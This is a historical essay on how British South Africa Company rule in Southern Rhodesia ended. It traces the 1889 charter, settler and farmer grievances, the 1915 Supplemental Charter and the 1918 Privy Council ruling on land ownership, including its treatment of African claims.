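# The end of British South Africa Company rule in Southern Rhodesia: the 1922 referendum and the 1923 settlement

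## The Company, its charter and the people it governed, 1889 to 1902

In October 1922 the white voters of Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, chose to govern themselves under the British Crown rather than join South Africa. By October 1923 the British South Africa Company, a London business that had ruled the territory since 1890, no longer governed it. Africans, who made up about 24 in every 25 inhabitants, had almost no part in the choice.

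The British South Africa Company (the Company) was a chartered company, which owed its existence to a grant from the monarch rather than to registration, as an ordinary firm did. The grant could give a chartered company public functions, such as keeping order and making local laws, but it still had a board and shareholders who expected a return. Britain had recently used chartered companies in North Borneo, on the Niger and in East Africa.

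### Why the British government wanted a company

The charter appealed to the British government mainly because it promised to save money. Parliament voted large sums every year for the administration and police of the Bechuanaland Protectorate (now Botswana), which officials valued only as the road to the north. Lord Knutsford, the Secretary of State for the Colonies, hoped that a company would eventually take over this expense and pay for the lands beyond as well. In *Crown and Charter*, the historian Galbraith (1974) calls the policy "imperialism on the cheap". He adds that Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, also wanted to keep Portugal and the Transvaal, the Boer republic to the south, from expanding into the interior, and that the Company's promoters offered to do this at their own risk.

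Knutsford also argued that a charter would give the government more control over the promoters, because it came with conditions. They were free to register an ordinary company instead, which would have left the government with little hold over what they did in Africa. When the Privy Council later ruled on the territory's land, in *In re Southern Rhodesia* (1919), it accepted that this consideration had influenced him.

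Some members of Parliament disliked the idea. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Sir George Campbell asked in August 1889 whether the House of Commons could discuss the matter before a private company could "involve the country in great responsibilities". Baron Henry de Worms, the junior colonial minister, replied that the charter could not wait for the next session, and that the Company would get no governing powers anywhere without the government's approval. Hansard records that Sir John Swinburne went further the same day and attacked a grant of full rights "only stopping short of Sovereignty" over an immense district. His description was fair, but he was not a neutral critic, because he held an old mining concession in the region. Galbraith found that Alfred Beit, one of the Company's promoters, bought him off for £10,000.

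### The charter and clause 33

The Crown granted the charter on 29 October 1889. Before it could govern anyone, the Company had to acquire powers of government from African rulers and get the Secretary of State's approval for each acquisition. The charter's conditions, which The London Gazette printed that December, look strict. The Company could keep a police force and make ordinances (local laws), but the ordinances needed the Secretary of State's consent. If he objected to the Company's treatment of the inhabitants, it had to follow his directions. Its courts had to pay careful regard to African law on land, goods and inheritance. Each year, the Company had to send him accounts of its public revenue and administrative spending, separate from its commercial profits.

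In 1889 the Company held only limited rights from Lobengula, king of the Ndebele (the "Matabele" of British documents). He had signed the Rudd Concession in October 1888 in return for 1,000 rifles and £100 a month. It covered only minerals, and he soon disowned it and complained to the Queen that the concession-hunters had defrauded him. The British government backed the concession anyway, but warned the Company in writing that mineral rights carried no right to govern. In 1891 Lobengula gave a German financier, Lippert, the right to grant farms and building plots. The Company bought that concession too, but it never obtained any power to govern from Lobengula.

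Clause 33 of the charter, as printed in The London Gazette, allowed the Crown to "add to alter or repeal" the charter's provisions 25 years after its date and at the end of every ten years after that. The Crown could therefore end the Company's rule in October 1914, or in 1924. It could not use the clause to take away the Company's commercial rights, because a proviso confined the power to "administrative and public matters". If the Crown wanted buildings and works that the Company used for public purposes, it had to pay reasonable compensation.

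The Privy Council recorded that British officials regarded this as a "novel principle" that let them answer complaints that they were locking up a large part of South Africa indefinitely in the hands of a commercial association. In March 1914 the government's Law Officers advised the Colonial Office, the ministry that supervised the Company, that if the Crown missed one of the clause's dates, it would have to wait ten more years. Outside those dates, the Crown could act only under Clause 35, which provided for revocation if the Company substantially failed to keep to the charter's terms or to advance the interests that its founders had promised to serve.

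Galbraith thinks the controls were "little more than a façade", and the evidence from the first six years supports this. The Secretary of State had the right to decide any dispute between the Company and a chief, but did not use it in those years. Three of the seven founding directors represented the public interest and held their seats until they died or resigned. Two of them, the Dukes of Abercorn and Fife, gave the Company's business little attention. The third, Albert Grey, was conscientious but became captivated by Cecil Rhodes. Rhodes, a diamond magnate, supplied much of the money and, as managing director in South Africa, had full powers to act for the board. He was also prime minister of the Cape Colony from 1890.

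### Occupation, conquest and risings

In mid-1890 the Company sent a column of settlers and police into Mashonaland, the country of the Shona people, north-east of Lobengula's capital. It promised each pioneer 15 mining claims and a farm of about 3,000 acres. The men marched a thousand miles, 400 of them through dense forest where they had to cut the road, and on 13 September they raised the British flag at Salisbury, now Harare. Then the rains closed the river crossings and the price of food rose to £70 a ton. The first season made it obvious that the country would need roads, telegraphs and railways before many settlers would come, and that land would bring in very little until they did.

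War with the Ndebele followed in 1893, and accounts differ over who was to blame. The Privy Council said that an Ndebele force entered the Company's settlement at Victoria, killed many Shona and threatened the settlers, and that "a collision followed". The raid, in July, certainly happened, but Galbraith, who worked from the Company's own correspondence, shows that the crisis that followed was largely manufactured. Johannes Colenbrander, whom Lobengula trusted as a go-between, was in the Company's pay. He told the king that troops were coming while he warned whites that Ndebele regiments were on the march. Leander Starr Jameson, who ran Mashonaland for the Company, reported a hostile force of 7,000 that seems never to have existed. Because of such reports, the High Commissioner, Britain's senior official in South Africa, let Jameson use whatever means he needed to make the Ndebele withdraw.

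The campaign was short and one-sided, and cost about £66,000 in direct expenses. Lobengula fled, and died in January 1894. No African sovereign remained from whom the Company could claim authority, so its right to govern now rested on the Crown alone. The courts did not settle what this meant for the land until 1918.

The government could have taken over at this point, but Lord Ripon, by then Secretary of State, saw "serious objections" to making the territory a Crown colony. He instead extended the arrangements already in use in Mashonaland through an Order in Council, a law that the monarch makes on the advice of ministers. Issued in July 1894, it gave the Company the general administration of both regions, under an Administrator and a council of four, whom the Company appointed with the Secretary of State's approval. The Company could now levy taxes. A Land Commission was to assign the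 Ndebele people land "sufficient and suitable" for their farming and grazing, though the Company kept the minerals beneath it.

Within two years this government had nearly collapsed. At the end of 1895 Jameson led the Company's police on a failed raid into the Transvaal, which left few men to defend Matabeleland, the Ndebele country. The Ndebele rose in March 1896, after forced labour, a new hut tax, drought, and a cattle plague. The Shona rose the same year. Rhodes negotiated peace with the Ndebele leaders that October, and the Company put down the main Shona rising by force during 1897. By one estimate, about 8,000 Africans and 450 whites died, the latter including 372 local settlers.

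### How government worked after 1898

The raid and the risings persuaded the British government that it had supervised the Company too loosely. A new Order in Council of October 1898 added a Resident Commissioner, appointed by the Colonial Office, to monitor the Company-appointed Administrator, who ran the territory from day to day. The Resident Commissioner reported to the High Commissioner in South Africa, who reported to the Colonial Office. The Company also had to publish detailed yearly accounts of the territory's revenue and spending, and submit its administrative accounts to an annual audit.

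The same Order created a Legislative Council, which first met in May 1899. Settlers elected four of its members and the Company nominated five, so the nominated members could defeat the elected ones whenever they voted together. The Administrator presided and could veto any law, while the Resident Commissioner sat without a vote. Only the Administrator, acting on the Company's instructions, or someone with his written authority could propose a fiscal vote.

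*The political economy of Southern Rhodesia* traces the elected seats to a series of public meetings and appeals to Rhodes in which settlers asked for them, all of which the Company ignored before 1896. The Company conceded the seats when its position with the Crown changed. After the risings the Crown might have revoked the charter, and Rhodes himself then proposed elected members to the Colonial Office, which apparently saw them as a check on the Company.

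To vote, a person had to be a male British subject aged 21 or over who could write down his address and occupation. He also had to meet one of three tests:

- ownership of a registered mining claim in Southern Rhodesia
- six months' residence, and occupation of immovable property worth at least £75
- six months' residence, and wages or salary of at least £50 a year.

There was a single voters' roll with no formal racial bar, but the financial qualifications were the main barrier to Africans voting. When a Company official proposed in the early 1900s to double the tax on Africans from £1 to £2 a year, the Colonial Office refused on the ground that they earned on average fifty shillings a month. That is £30 a year, £20 short of the wage test. Few Africans had been taught to write, which was a further barrier.

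The electorate came from a very small community. Southern Rhodesia had about 12,600 white people in 1904 and 23,606 in 1911. In 1927, four years after the Company's rule ended, it had 38,200 white people and 922,000 Africans.

### A government that was also a business

Galbraith describes the Company as a "giant concessionaire". It held rights over minerals and land and planned to profit when other people put capital and labour into them, rather than dig for gold or farm on any scale itself. Under its early mining rules, a prospector who found payable gold had to form a company and give the Company half the shares. Until about 1905, according to Machingaidze in *Company rule and agricultural development*, its hopes lay in a "Second Rand", a goldfield to match the one at Johannesburg. From the start, it treated the land as a commercial asset to sell to settlers on easy terms, and it dismissed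 African rights to it.

Gold earned the Company less than it had hoped. Only two mining companies were floated on the London Stock Exchange in 1893, and they brought the Company £116,270, according to Zimfieldguide's *The British South Africa Company*, which draws on Koke's *Unfulfilled Promises and Desires* (2024). The police alone had cost about £150,000 a year until Rhodes and Jameson cut the force from 650 men to 150. For a time, only a monthly subsidy from De Beers, Rhodes's diamond company, kept the Company solvent.

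As a government, the Company also drew income from customs duties, licences, court fines, postal and telegraph charges, and the hut tax, which began in 1894 at ten shillings a hut. Africans paid nearly £130,000 of the £435,000 total revenue in 1903–4 through taxes and customs, Zimfieldguide reports, and they had no representative in the Council that voted the taxes. Revenue still fell short of the cost of government each year. The Company covered these administrative deficits from its own funds and, unlike the chartered companies on the Niger and in East Africa, received no help from the Colonial Office.

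It was unclear whether the money the Company made from selling land was public revenue, which would reduce the deficit, or private profit, which belonged to the shareholders. For several years the published accounts did not separate land receipts from other income. In 1896 Joseph Chamberlain, then Secretary of State, held that all of it was public revenue. He pointed out that the Company did no mining itself and traded no more than colonial governments ordinarily did when they sold state land or ran railways. The Company did not argue, and after some delay it sent in accounts that purported to follow his instruction. The question seemed to be a bookkeeping matter until 1902, when the Legislative Council heard the argument that the Company, as the government, should tax its own landholdings.

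## Why the settlers turned against the Company, 1902 to 1917

Speakers in the 1902 debate accepted the Company's claim to own the land and minerals only "for the sake of argument", and they wanted it to tax itself in proportion to its holdings. The Privy Council later dated the land controversy from this debate. The Company responded by removing the proceeds of land sales from its estimates of public revenue and apparently moving them to its private commercial account. This undid in practice what Chamberlain had required in 1896.

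Every pound moved in this way made the administrative deficit a pound larger. According to Zimfieldguide's *Administration and Government 1889*, settlers objected because the country lost capital that it needed for development and because the Crown would think them too poor to govern themselves. Ethel Tawse Jollie, a leading opponent of the Company, put the land sales and rents that went to the commercial account at £1,155,000, and blamed this for the small public budgets of 1907 to 1918. Machingaidze, who quotes her, adds that from 1908 the Company's formal separation of its administrative and commercial business made the quarrel over the land worse.

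The first protests came from the towns. In *Rhodesian History* (1975), M. Elaine Lee traced the origins of the settler parties and found that businessmen led the campaigns to end the charter in 1902, 1904 and 1906, when trade was poor. The campaigns collapsed after the Company pleased the miners by easing its gold royalties and the traders by cutting railway rates. Farmers were harder to satisfy, because much of what they wanted already belonged to the miners.

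### Miners on the farm

In most of southern Africa, a landowner had the sole right to prospect on his own farm, according to Zimfieldguide's *The British South Africa Company and the impact of early gold mining*. In Southern Rhodesia, the Company kept the minerals for itself and opened nearly the whole country to prospectors. By Machingaidze's figures, nearly 95% of white farmers in 1913 had come from South Africa, so many had probably seen a system that treated farmers better.

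Under the Mines and Minerals Ordinance of 1895, as Lee explains, anyone with a prospecting licence could enter a farm and search it. He could take water for domestic use and graze 20 draught animals free, though he needed the occupier's consent for horned cattle. He could also cut timber at a price fixed by regulation. The law barred him only from cultivated land, the 200 yards around an inhabited house, and ground set aside for townships, buildings, roads or dams. If he registered a block of claims, he could bring as many draught animals as the work needed, cattle included, for a shilling a head per month. A farmer who wanted the miner's animals fenced in had to pay half the cost of the fence.

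How much more a farmer gave up depended on his title deed:

- The Victoria Agreement title, which went to the men who had fought in Matabeleland in 1893, was the most generous. The owner received half of the Company's income from mining claims on his land.
- The holder of a Pioneer grant lost any ground that a registered claim covered, without compensation.
- A Permit of Occupation, the common way to buy land over time after 1900, barred the farmer from selling timber, and from trading or letting a store site without the Company's permission.
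- The Gold Belt title, which the Company's board approved in 1905, kept the ban on trade and also reserved all the timber and water for the miner.

The Gold Belt title caused the most trouble. The Gold Belt was the mineral country, though the Company never fully defined its limits. In the 1890s most people believed that mining and farming could not thrive side by side, and the Company let settlers lease land there but not select it for farms. By the early 1900s buyers had taken much of the best land elsewhere, and the Gold Belt had both rich soil and customers. Few farms ran as commercial businesses before 1906, and many farmers got by on selling timber to nearby mines, carrying goods for them, or trading. The new title gave settlers farmland in the Gold Belt but reserved the timber and forbade them to trade.

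### Why the Company could not give way

Lord Selborne, the High Commissioner, heard demands for better title to land and water when he visited in October 1906. The following year a party of Company directors spent thirteen weeks in the territory. They agreed that the farmers had a case and promised to simplify the titles, but only on terms that the miners would also accept.

The two sides met in March 1908. The Rhodesia Chamber of Mines, in Bulawayo, was conciliatory. It had little to lose, since it represented mainly large companies and the Company issued no Gold Belt titles in Matabeleland. The Salisbury Chamber of Mines and the smallworkers, who ran small mines on their own account, fought every proposal. Lee notes that most miners worked on margins as thin as the farmers', so a new charge for grazing or water could turn a small profit into a loss.

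The conference recognised the landowner's inherent right to timber, grazing and water. It agreed on a grazing fee of a shilling a month for each horned animal, but not on terms for timber. When the settlement reached the Legislative Council as a bill, two mining representatives attacked it: Colonel Raleigh Grey, of the Salisbury Chamber, and Charles Coghlan, a lawyer for the Rhodesia Chamber of Mines who later led the campaign for self-government. The bill passed, but it confirmed the miners' rights to grazing, water and wood on the Gold Belt. The Mines Department also went on issuing Gold Belt titles, so the farmers lost most of what they had gained in March.

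The reason for this was public revenue, to which mining contributed more than farming did until 1945, according to *Farmers, miners and the state in colonial Zimbabwe (Southern Rhodesia), c.1895-1961* (2017). *Dilemmas in Conservationism in Colonial Zimbabwe, 1890 to 1930* gives the same reason for the miners' preferential access to timber in the Mazoe District. The Company met every administrative deficit itself, so its shareholders would have borne any fall in mining revenue. The mining bodies also warned that interference with their rights would frighten off investors.

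### What the Company did for farmers

The Company was generous in other ways. Machingaidze argues that it did a great deal to build up settler farming in Southern Rhodesia after 1908, contrary to Adam Smith's view that an exclusive company is the surest way to stunt a new colony. It had done much less before then. Lee reports that the agriculture budget for 1905 was £6,015, and that more than half of it went on administration.

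From 1908 the Agricultural Department hired tobacco and cotton experts, vets and scientists, who visited farms to give advice. The Company sold land at an average of 1s. 8d. an acre between 1908 and 1911, and ran central farms where newcomers could learn to farm. In 1912 it set up a Land Bank with a capital of £250,000, which offered ten-year mortgages of up to £2,000 at lower rates than the commercial banks. By Machingaidze's figures, settlers and land companies owned about 110,000 cattle in 1910 and roughly a million by the end of 1923, when the country was also a net exporter of maize.

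Africans paid for much of this. Their taxes and fees came to £209,423 in 1909–10, while the Native Department spent £52,640. The government also used the law to supply farmers with workers. The Private Locations Ordinance of 1908 limited a farm of 1,500 morgen (about 3,200 acres) to 40 African men, and fixed the number of months each had to work for the landlord. It targeted landowners who lived off rent from African tenants, whom neighbouring farmers wanted as labourers. When farmers demonstrated in Salisbury in September 1911 over a labour shortage, the government told its Native Commissioners to "place the position before their Chiefs". Machingaidze explains that this meant using the chiefs to force people into contract labour on settler farms.

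The Company had its own reasons to help farmers. H. Wilson Fox, its manager, calculated in 1912 that its land north and south of the Zambezi, valued at only five shillings an acre, was worth over £20 million, more than its mining and railway interests together. More farmers meant higher land prices and more railway freight, so cheap loans and free advice served the shareholders. A change in the mining law, however, threatened the Company's revenue.

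Machingaidze's evidence shows that the Company did not simply neglect farming, but it does not contradict Lee's account of the grievances. Land Bank loans helped farmers buy cattle but did not stop miners' oxen from grazing on their land. The Company's support for farming also enlarged the group with the most reason to complain. The number of white men in farming rose from 879 in 1904 to 2,067 in 1911. The voters' roll listed 389 people in agriculture in 1899, including transport riders and market gardeners, and 1,824 in 1914.

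### More seats, and what they could not do

Settlers won seats in the Legislative Council in steps, mostly after bursts of agitation. Zimfieldguide gives the numbers from 1903 onwards:

| Year | Elected by settlers | Nominated by the Company |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 4 | 5 |
| 1903 | 7 | 7 |
| 1907 | 7 | 5 |
| 1914 | 12 | 6 |

The 1907 change gave the elected members their first majority. That March, Grey, who was close to the directors, had warned them that the country was now prosperous and no longer depended on the Company. He said they should give up their "silent and cast-iron form of government". The visiting directors then promised to cut the number of nominated members to five. Fox later admitted that most settlers had not asked for so much and that, because of "faulty drafting", the promise went further than the Company intended.

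At first the elected majority depended on the Company's goodwill, because the law still provided for seven nominated members. The elected members soon used their majority to pass a resolution asking the British government to decide whether the Company owned the unalienated land (land not yet granted to anyone) and which charges counted as public revenue. They said they could not deal properly with the budgets put before them without an answer.

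The elected majority did not become law until 1911, and His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Correspondence Relating to the Constitution of Southern Rhodesia* (1914) records the argument over it. As a safeguard, the Company's draft of January 1911 would have let the Administrator spend public revenue at his own discretion whenever the Council passed no budget, or one that he thought insufficient or unsuitable. The directors argued that the Council had no responsibility for running the country and could paralyse those who did. The constitution did have this weakness, because elected members could refuse money to officials they could not replace. But the elected members had unanimously rejected an earlier version of the proposals, and Lewis Harcourt, the Secretary of State, held that the new clause did not fulfil the promise of 1907. In April the Company submitted revised drafts, but complained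 that they would not let it meet its obligations in all circumstances.

The Order in Council that followed still protected the Company's property. Its sixth article, which the Privy Council quotes, barred the Legislative Council from considering any tax or any spending of public revenue unless the Administrator had first recommended it in the same session. Under the seventh, it needed his consent to proceed with any ordinance that interfered with the Company's land or other rights. The settlers now had a lawful majority, but they could not use it to impose the tax they had called for in 1902. They could refuse to vote money for the administration, but this would not have cut off its income, because customs duties, the hut tax and licences all rested on permanent laws.

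### The labour tax, the League and the election of 1914

In December 1911 the Council passed an ordinance that charged every employer a shilling a month for each labourer to fund the Rhodesia Native Labour Bureau, a recruiting agency that had offered farmers only a tenth of its recruits. The Bureau was in financial trouble, partly because Nyasaland (now Malawi) had stopped it from recruiting there after so many workers died on Rhodesian mines. Farmers who found their own labour now had to pay for an agency they did not use. Their single representative in the Council opposed the tax at first, but the Administration persuaded him to support it.

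The farmers organised a Defence Committee and refused to pay. Of about 4,500 employers liable, 1,600 refused in January 1912 and 1,800 by February. The Administrator threatened to use force, then gave way, and in May the Company's government asked the Secretary of State to disallow its own ordinance. It also proposed more elected seats and better representation for rural areas, which led to the twelve seats of 1914. Lee thinks the episode made the Company realise how much its rule depended on the settlers' co-operation.

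The Rhodesian League, a party formed in Bulawayo in May 1912, aimed to end Company rule when the charter's first 25 years ran out in October 1914. Its founders had little to do with farming, but farmers soon adopted it and made up most of the signatories to its manifesto in November. The press and leading mining figures accused it of secretly working to bring Southern Rhodesia into the Union of South Africa. In January 1914, shortly before the election, the Company's directors visited again and held another conference with farmers and miners, which agreed to widen the protected area around permanent buildings and to close fallow land to prospectors.

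The League's candidates lost, holding one seat out of twelve after an election petition, although candidates who wanted to end Company rule had won 2,140 of the 5,057 effective votes (42%). Of those 2,140 votes, 1,883 were for responsible government, meaning ministers who answered to an elected legislature. Lee blames the defeat partly on the candidates' narrow appeal, but mainly on pressure from the Company and the mining interests. Mining members of the new Council then attacked and weakened the bill to carry out the January agreement.

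Lee argues more broadly that economic conflict produced the demand for self-government, and that historians had relied too much on the settlers' "British instincts" to explain it. Much of the evidence supports her. Before 1912 the campaigns grew in bad years and faded after concessions, and the two sides divided largely by occupation. But farmers did not cast all the votes against the Company in 1914. Even if every farmer on the roll had voted against it, more than 300 of those votes would have come from other people. The settlers who met Selborne in 1906 had also asked for the commercial interest to be removed from public affairs, which traders and clerks could support as well as farmers. Even members elected as supporters of the charter would not accept the Company's claim to the land. Two days after the new Council opened in April 1914, it resolved that the unalienated land was not the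 Company's private property.

Madimu, Msindo and Swart (2018), in *Farmer–Miner Contestations and the British South Africa Company in Colonial Zimbabwe, 1895–1923*, also doubt that economic weight can explain the result, because mining remained economically powerful even as political power moved towards the farmers. They credit the farmers' activism, especially the tax strike. The change of government did not quickly bring the farmers what they wanted. Lee dates the abolition of the Gold Belt title to the 1930s, while Madimu and colleagues find that farmers in those areas waited until 1961 for a share of the resources that the mining law had reserved for miners.

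### The Supplemental Charter of 1915

The supporters of self-government lost in 1914 but still won a concession from the British government. In a second article, in the Central Africa Historical Association's *Rhodesian History* (1977), Lee attributes this to the size of their vote. The Company's administration was to continue for another ten years, but the Colonial Office wanted a way to end it sooner. The Law Officers had advised that the Crown had no power to shorten the ten-year periods, so the Colonial Office could not arrange this alone. According to a Colonial Office letter of November 1914, printed with Simon, Buckmaster and Ricketts's *Opinion of the Law Officers of the Crown and Mr. G. W. Ricketts* (1914), the Company agreed to a change in its charter.

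The *Draft Supplemental Charter*, which the Law Officers approved that December, allowed the Legislative Council to ask the Crown for responsible government at any time after 29 October 1914. The request needed an absolute majority of the Council's members, so absences and abstentions counted against it. The Council had twelve elected members and six nominated ones, so the settlers could reach that majority without votes from the Company's side. The Crown could change the charter if it should "think fit to accede" to the request, but it did not have to agree, and the draft set no deadline for an answer.

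Under another clause, the Company gave up compensation from the Crown for public buildings and works built wholly out of public revenue after October 1914, and accepted a reduced share where public revenue had met part of the cost. A future government would therefore not have to buy buildings that the territory's taxpayers had already paid for. The Crown issued the charter on 13 March 1915.

### The plan to join the two Rhodesias

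The war interrupted settler politics, but the Company revived them in 1917 by trying to amalgamate Southern Rhodesia with Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia. The Company also governed Northern Rhodesia and, according to Machingaidze, had long treated it as a reservoir of labour for the south. The plan threatened the settlers' new route to self-government, because the 1915 clause depended on a majority in Southern Rhodesia's Legislative Council, and a merged territory would presumably have needed a new Council.

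Leading members of the Rhodesia Agricultural Union, the farmers' national body, responded by founding the Responsible Government Association immediately after the Union's congress that year. Like the League, it was led mainly by farmers and drew its support from the countryside. The mining companies and most employers stayed out of it. Lee thinks it would have done little better than the League if the courts had not ruled the following year on who owned the land.

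## The court case over who owned the land, 1914 to 1918

The British government turned down the elected members' 1908 request for a decision on the unalienated land. By 1914 it could not put the question off much longer, because the charter's first 25 years were about to end. The Colonial Office (1914) gave this reason in a letter to the Law Officers that March. Harcourt had proposed sending the dispute to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the London court that heard appeals from the colonies and advised the monarch on legal questions. The Company accepted, but it worried that it might face a claim from the Crown as well as the settlers. The Crown had never made such a claim. Officials described their attitude as impartial, and understood the Company's case to be "Concessions plus conquest plus occupation".

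The Legislative Council put the settlers' side in its resolution of 17 April 1914, which made three claims:

- The Company had never acquired the unalienated land as its commercial or private property. It could dispose of land only because the Crown had given it that power as the governing body.
- If the Company had acquired any ownership, it held the land purely as a public asset. As a business, it had no right to the land or to the money from it.
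- When the Company stopped governing, the land that remained would belong to the government that took its place.

In July the Crown asked the Privy Council whether these claims were well founded. The hearing did not begin until 16 April 1918 and ended on 2 May. The Company, the elected members, the Africans and the Crown each had separate counsel. Lord Sumner read the five judges' report on 29 July.

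Newspapers disagreed about how much land was at stake. A London cable in the Dominion's *Biggest Land Case in History* (1918) put it at 72 million acres, while another press report, *An Empire Lawsuit*, put it at about 50 million. The difference may come from the African reserves, which counted as unalienated land along with the Company's own ranches and the unsettled country. Farms the Company had already sold were not at stake, because all parties accepted the buyers' title as valid.

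### The Company's concessions and its occupation

English courts presumed that a conqueror left existing private property alone unless he expressly took it away. The Company therefore looked for a title from before the war of 1893, and it could offer two documents from Lobengula.

The Rudd Concession did little to support the Company's claim to the land. The Law Officers had advised the Colonial Office in 1914 that the concession gave a right to dig for minerals, and that any right to enter and use land came from that right, not from owning the soil. The judges agreed that the concession hardly affected the surface. They also noted that the Crown had always recognised the mineral rights as valid, so the Company kept those rights whoever owned the land.

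The Lippert Concession of November 1891 was more promising. Lobengula had given Lippert, for £1,000 down and £500 a year, the exclusive right for 100 years to lay out, grant or lease farms, townships and grazing areas, and to keep the rents and taxes from them. The Company admitted that this was not a sale in the English sense, but argued that the court should treat the grant as complete because Lobengula knew nothing of English freehold and had given away every right over land that he did know about. The Privy Council found this absurd. Lord Sumner said that, on the same reasoning, a man who could count only to ten and sold ten bullocks would have sold his whole herd.

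The judges found nothing in the wording of the concession that transferred land to Lippert. He could allot land to other people, but only in Lobengula's name. If Lobengula had gone back on the deal, Lippert would have had a claim against him personally, but not to the land. The contract might have bound a son who inherited the throne, but it did not bind a conqueror. The Company had also never acted as if it relied on the concession, since it made grants in its own name and did not pay the yearly sum. The judges added that the Company's reading would have made Lippert the owner of the whole kingdom, including the grave of Lobengula's father, and left the Ndebele dependent on his goodwill for somewhere to grow food. They concluded that the concession was "valueless" as a title deed.

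The judges did not examine how Lippert had obtained the concession. Officials had reported to the High Commissioner at the time that its terms matched Lobengula's understanding exactly. The judges accepted this, though they remarked drily that it meant Lobengula had more acumen than one might have supposed. In May 1914 F. R. Thompson, who had helped to negotiate the Rudd Concession, had offered to give evidence about the validity of Lobengula's grants. Harcourt asked the Law Officers how to keep the question out of court, because he thought that such evidence, especially from Africans, would cause endless delay.

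Some evidence became public only after the ruling. According to Hansard (1920), Colonel Wedgwood, an MP who often argued on the Africans' behalf, asked about a letter that Lippert had sent to the High Commissioner when the Company took over his concession. Leopold Amery, the junior colonial minister, confirmed that he had seen it. In the letter, Lippert reported Lobengula's claim that he had not given up his sovereign rights over the land. The letter would have damaged the Company's case, but its claim based on the concession failed anyway.

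The Company also argued that it had openly occupied and sold the land for more than twenty years while the Crown looked on. Southern Rhodesian law gave title to a person who had held land for long enough, but the required period had not passed. The judges also thought that the Company's conduct was as consistent with being a government agent as with being an owner. Its directors had told shareholders in speeches that it owned the whole country, and copies of the speeches had gone to the Colonial Office, but the judges did not think anyone there had a duty to read them.

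The judges also held that the Company's accounts did not settle who owned the land, because the Company had not given up any right by following Chamberlain's instruction to count land receipts as public revenue, or gained one by abandoning that practice.

### A conquest without annexation

The Crown had never formally annexed Matabeleland or Mashonaland. The Company argued that the land had therefore never become the Crown's, and that its own occupation gave it a better title than anyone else could show. There was also an argument that the fighting of 1893 had not been a war at all, and that the Company had merely restored order and filled the place Lobengula had left empty. Lord Sumner called this "fanciful". Before Lobengula fled, the white forces had fought three battles against armies of 5,000 to 8,000 men, and the Crown's Bechuanaland Border Police had taken part.

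The judges held that when a British company's forces conquered a country, they did so on behalf of the Crown, and ministers then decided what to do with it. The Crown usually announced an annexation by proclamation, but the law did not require this, just as it did not require a declaration of war before fighting could begin. The Crown had made its intention plain through the Orders in Council of 1894 and 1898, which appointed the Company to govern, provided for African reserves and approved a system of white settlement on the rest of the land. The Crown had thereby taken the right to dispose of all land not in private hands, which made it the owner.

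This went well beyond what the Crown's advisers had believed in 1914. The Colonial Office had then told the Law Officers flatly that the war was not a conquest on behalf of the Crown, because Britain governed Southern Rhodesia under the Foreign Jurisdiction Act of 1890, a law for places outside British territory. The Law Officers found the question one of "extreme difficulty". They thought the Crown could declare the unalienated land its own if nobody else proved a title, but they doubted that it had any title until it made that declaration. Four years later the Attorney-General asked the court for a positive declaration in the Crown's favour, which made the Crown the second opponent the Company had worried about.

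The judges had to explain how the Company had sold so much of the land if the Crown owned it. The deeds bore the Company's seal, but the Administrator had witnessed them, not the directors or the company secretary. The judges concluded that the Company had sold Crown land on the Crown's behalf, under regulations that had the force of law. This protected the settlers' titles without making the Company the owner. The Company would have needed a grant from the Crown to own the land, and no such document existed. The judges said it was impossible to infer a gift of the whole country "without a word said or a paper signed".

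### Why the court rejected African ownership

The Africans had a case before the court only because a London campaign group, the Anti-Slavery and Aborigines' Protection Society, brought one. In 1914 the Society sent its organising secretary, John Harris, to Southern Rhodesia to collect sworn statements. According to Whitehead's *The Aborigines' Protection Society and White Settlers in Rhodesia, 1889-1930*, the Company forbade him to approach Africans, and once solicitors knew of the ban, none of them wanted the work. Most of the missionaries avoided him too, and he wrote home, "We have been cut dead and might have leprosy".

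Leslie Scott, a barrister and MP, argued the case. *The Struggle for Native Rights in Rhodesia* (Scott, 1918) contains extracts from his argument, which the society published or someone in its circle at least kept.

The society's part in this is a guess, because the extracts survive among the papers of the politician Charles Roden Buxton and the archive's record lists no publisher.

Scott argued that Africans had owned the land from time immemorial. Only legislation or their consent could end that ownership, he said, and there had been neither. In his view, Lobengula had held the land as a trustee for his people and could not give it away unless they agreed in an assembly. If the Company had any title, Scott argued, it too was a trustee, and the land would return to the Africans when the Company stopped governing.

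The judges called the evidence for this "respectable but slender", and blamed the war for cutting short the search for more. Whitehead's account suggests another cause, since the Company had kept Harris away from the witnesses he needed. Scott's side asked for a further inquiry to be held when times were better, but the judges could not see what power they had to order one. Lord Sumner described the Africans as "perhaps unconscious of possessing" any case.

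The judges then asked who the owners would be. Africans had moved a great deal between 1893 and 1914, and it was unclear whether the Ndebele and Shona of 1918 were the legal heirs of the people Lobengula had ruled. Everyone seemed to agree that ownership had been "tribal" or "communal", but nobody had shown precisely what that meant. The rights could survive the conquest only if they resembled private property.

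Lord Sumner said some peoples were "so low in the scale of social organization" that a court could not turn their customs into property rights. Others had legal ideas almost as precise as England's, and courts should enforce their rights after studying them. He placed the people of Southern Rhodesia closer to the first group. Lobengula assigned plots for cultivation, families moved on after short periods of farming, and according to a South African judgment of 1906 the Ndebele had no notion of separate ownership or sale of land. If Lobengula was a trustee, his people could enforce the trust only by fear or force.

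The judges thought that Lobengula's subjects might have had no more definite rights than a father's children. Other parts of the judgment are hard to reconcile with this view. Lord Sumner recorded that Lobengula had to consult a council of chiefs on important matters, and that the assent of the assembled people added authority to his actions. The judges were also ready to treat Lobengula as competent to make a contract with a German financier.

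The ranking did not decide the case, however. The judges said they need not inquire further into the nature of African rights, because the answer would be the same whether or not those rights were private property. The conquest had put any other rights at the Crown's disposal, and the Crown had extinguished any private property rights when it set aside reserves and opened the rest of the country to white settlers without African consent. Lord Sumner added that African ownership on Scott's terms would have made every settler a trespasser, and white settlement had been the purpose of the whole enterprise.

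The judges' reasoning is weakest where it treats the Company and Africans differently. They would not infer a grant to the Company from Orders in Council that did not mention one, but they inferred from much the same Orders that Africans had lost whatever land they owned, although the Crown had never expressly said so. They distinguished the two cases on the ground that the Orders had set up a complete new system of landholding that left no room for the old one.

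Later courts have rejected the ranking. In *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)*, the 1992 case that first recognised indigenous land title in Australian common law, Justice Gerard Brennan quoted Lord Sumner's passage and refused to let land rights depend on such comparisons, which he regarded as racially discriminatory. Brennan still accepted that a government could extinguish indigenous title if it showed a clear and plain intention to do so. To win in 1918, the Africans would therefore have needed the judges both to reject the ranking and to demand a clearer act of extinguishment.

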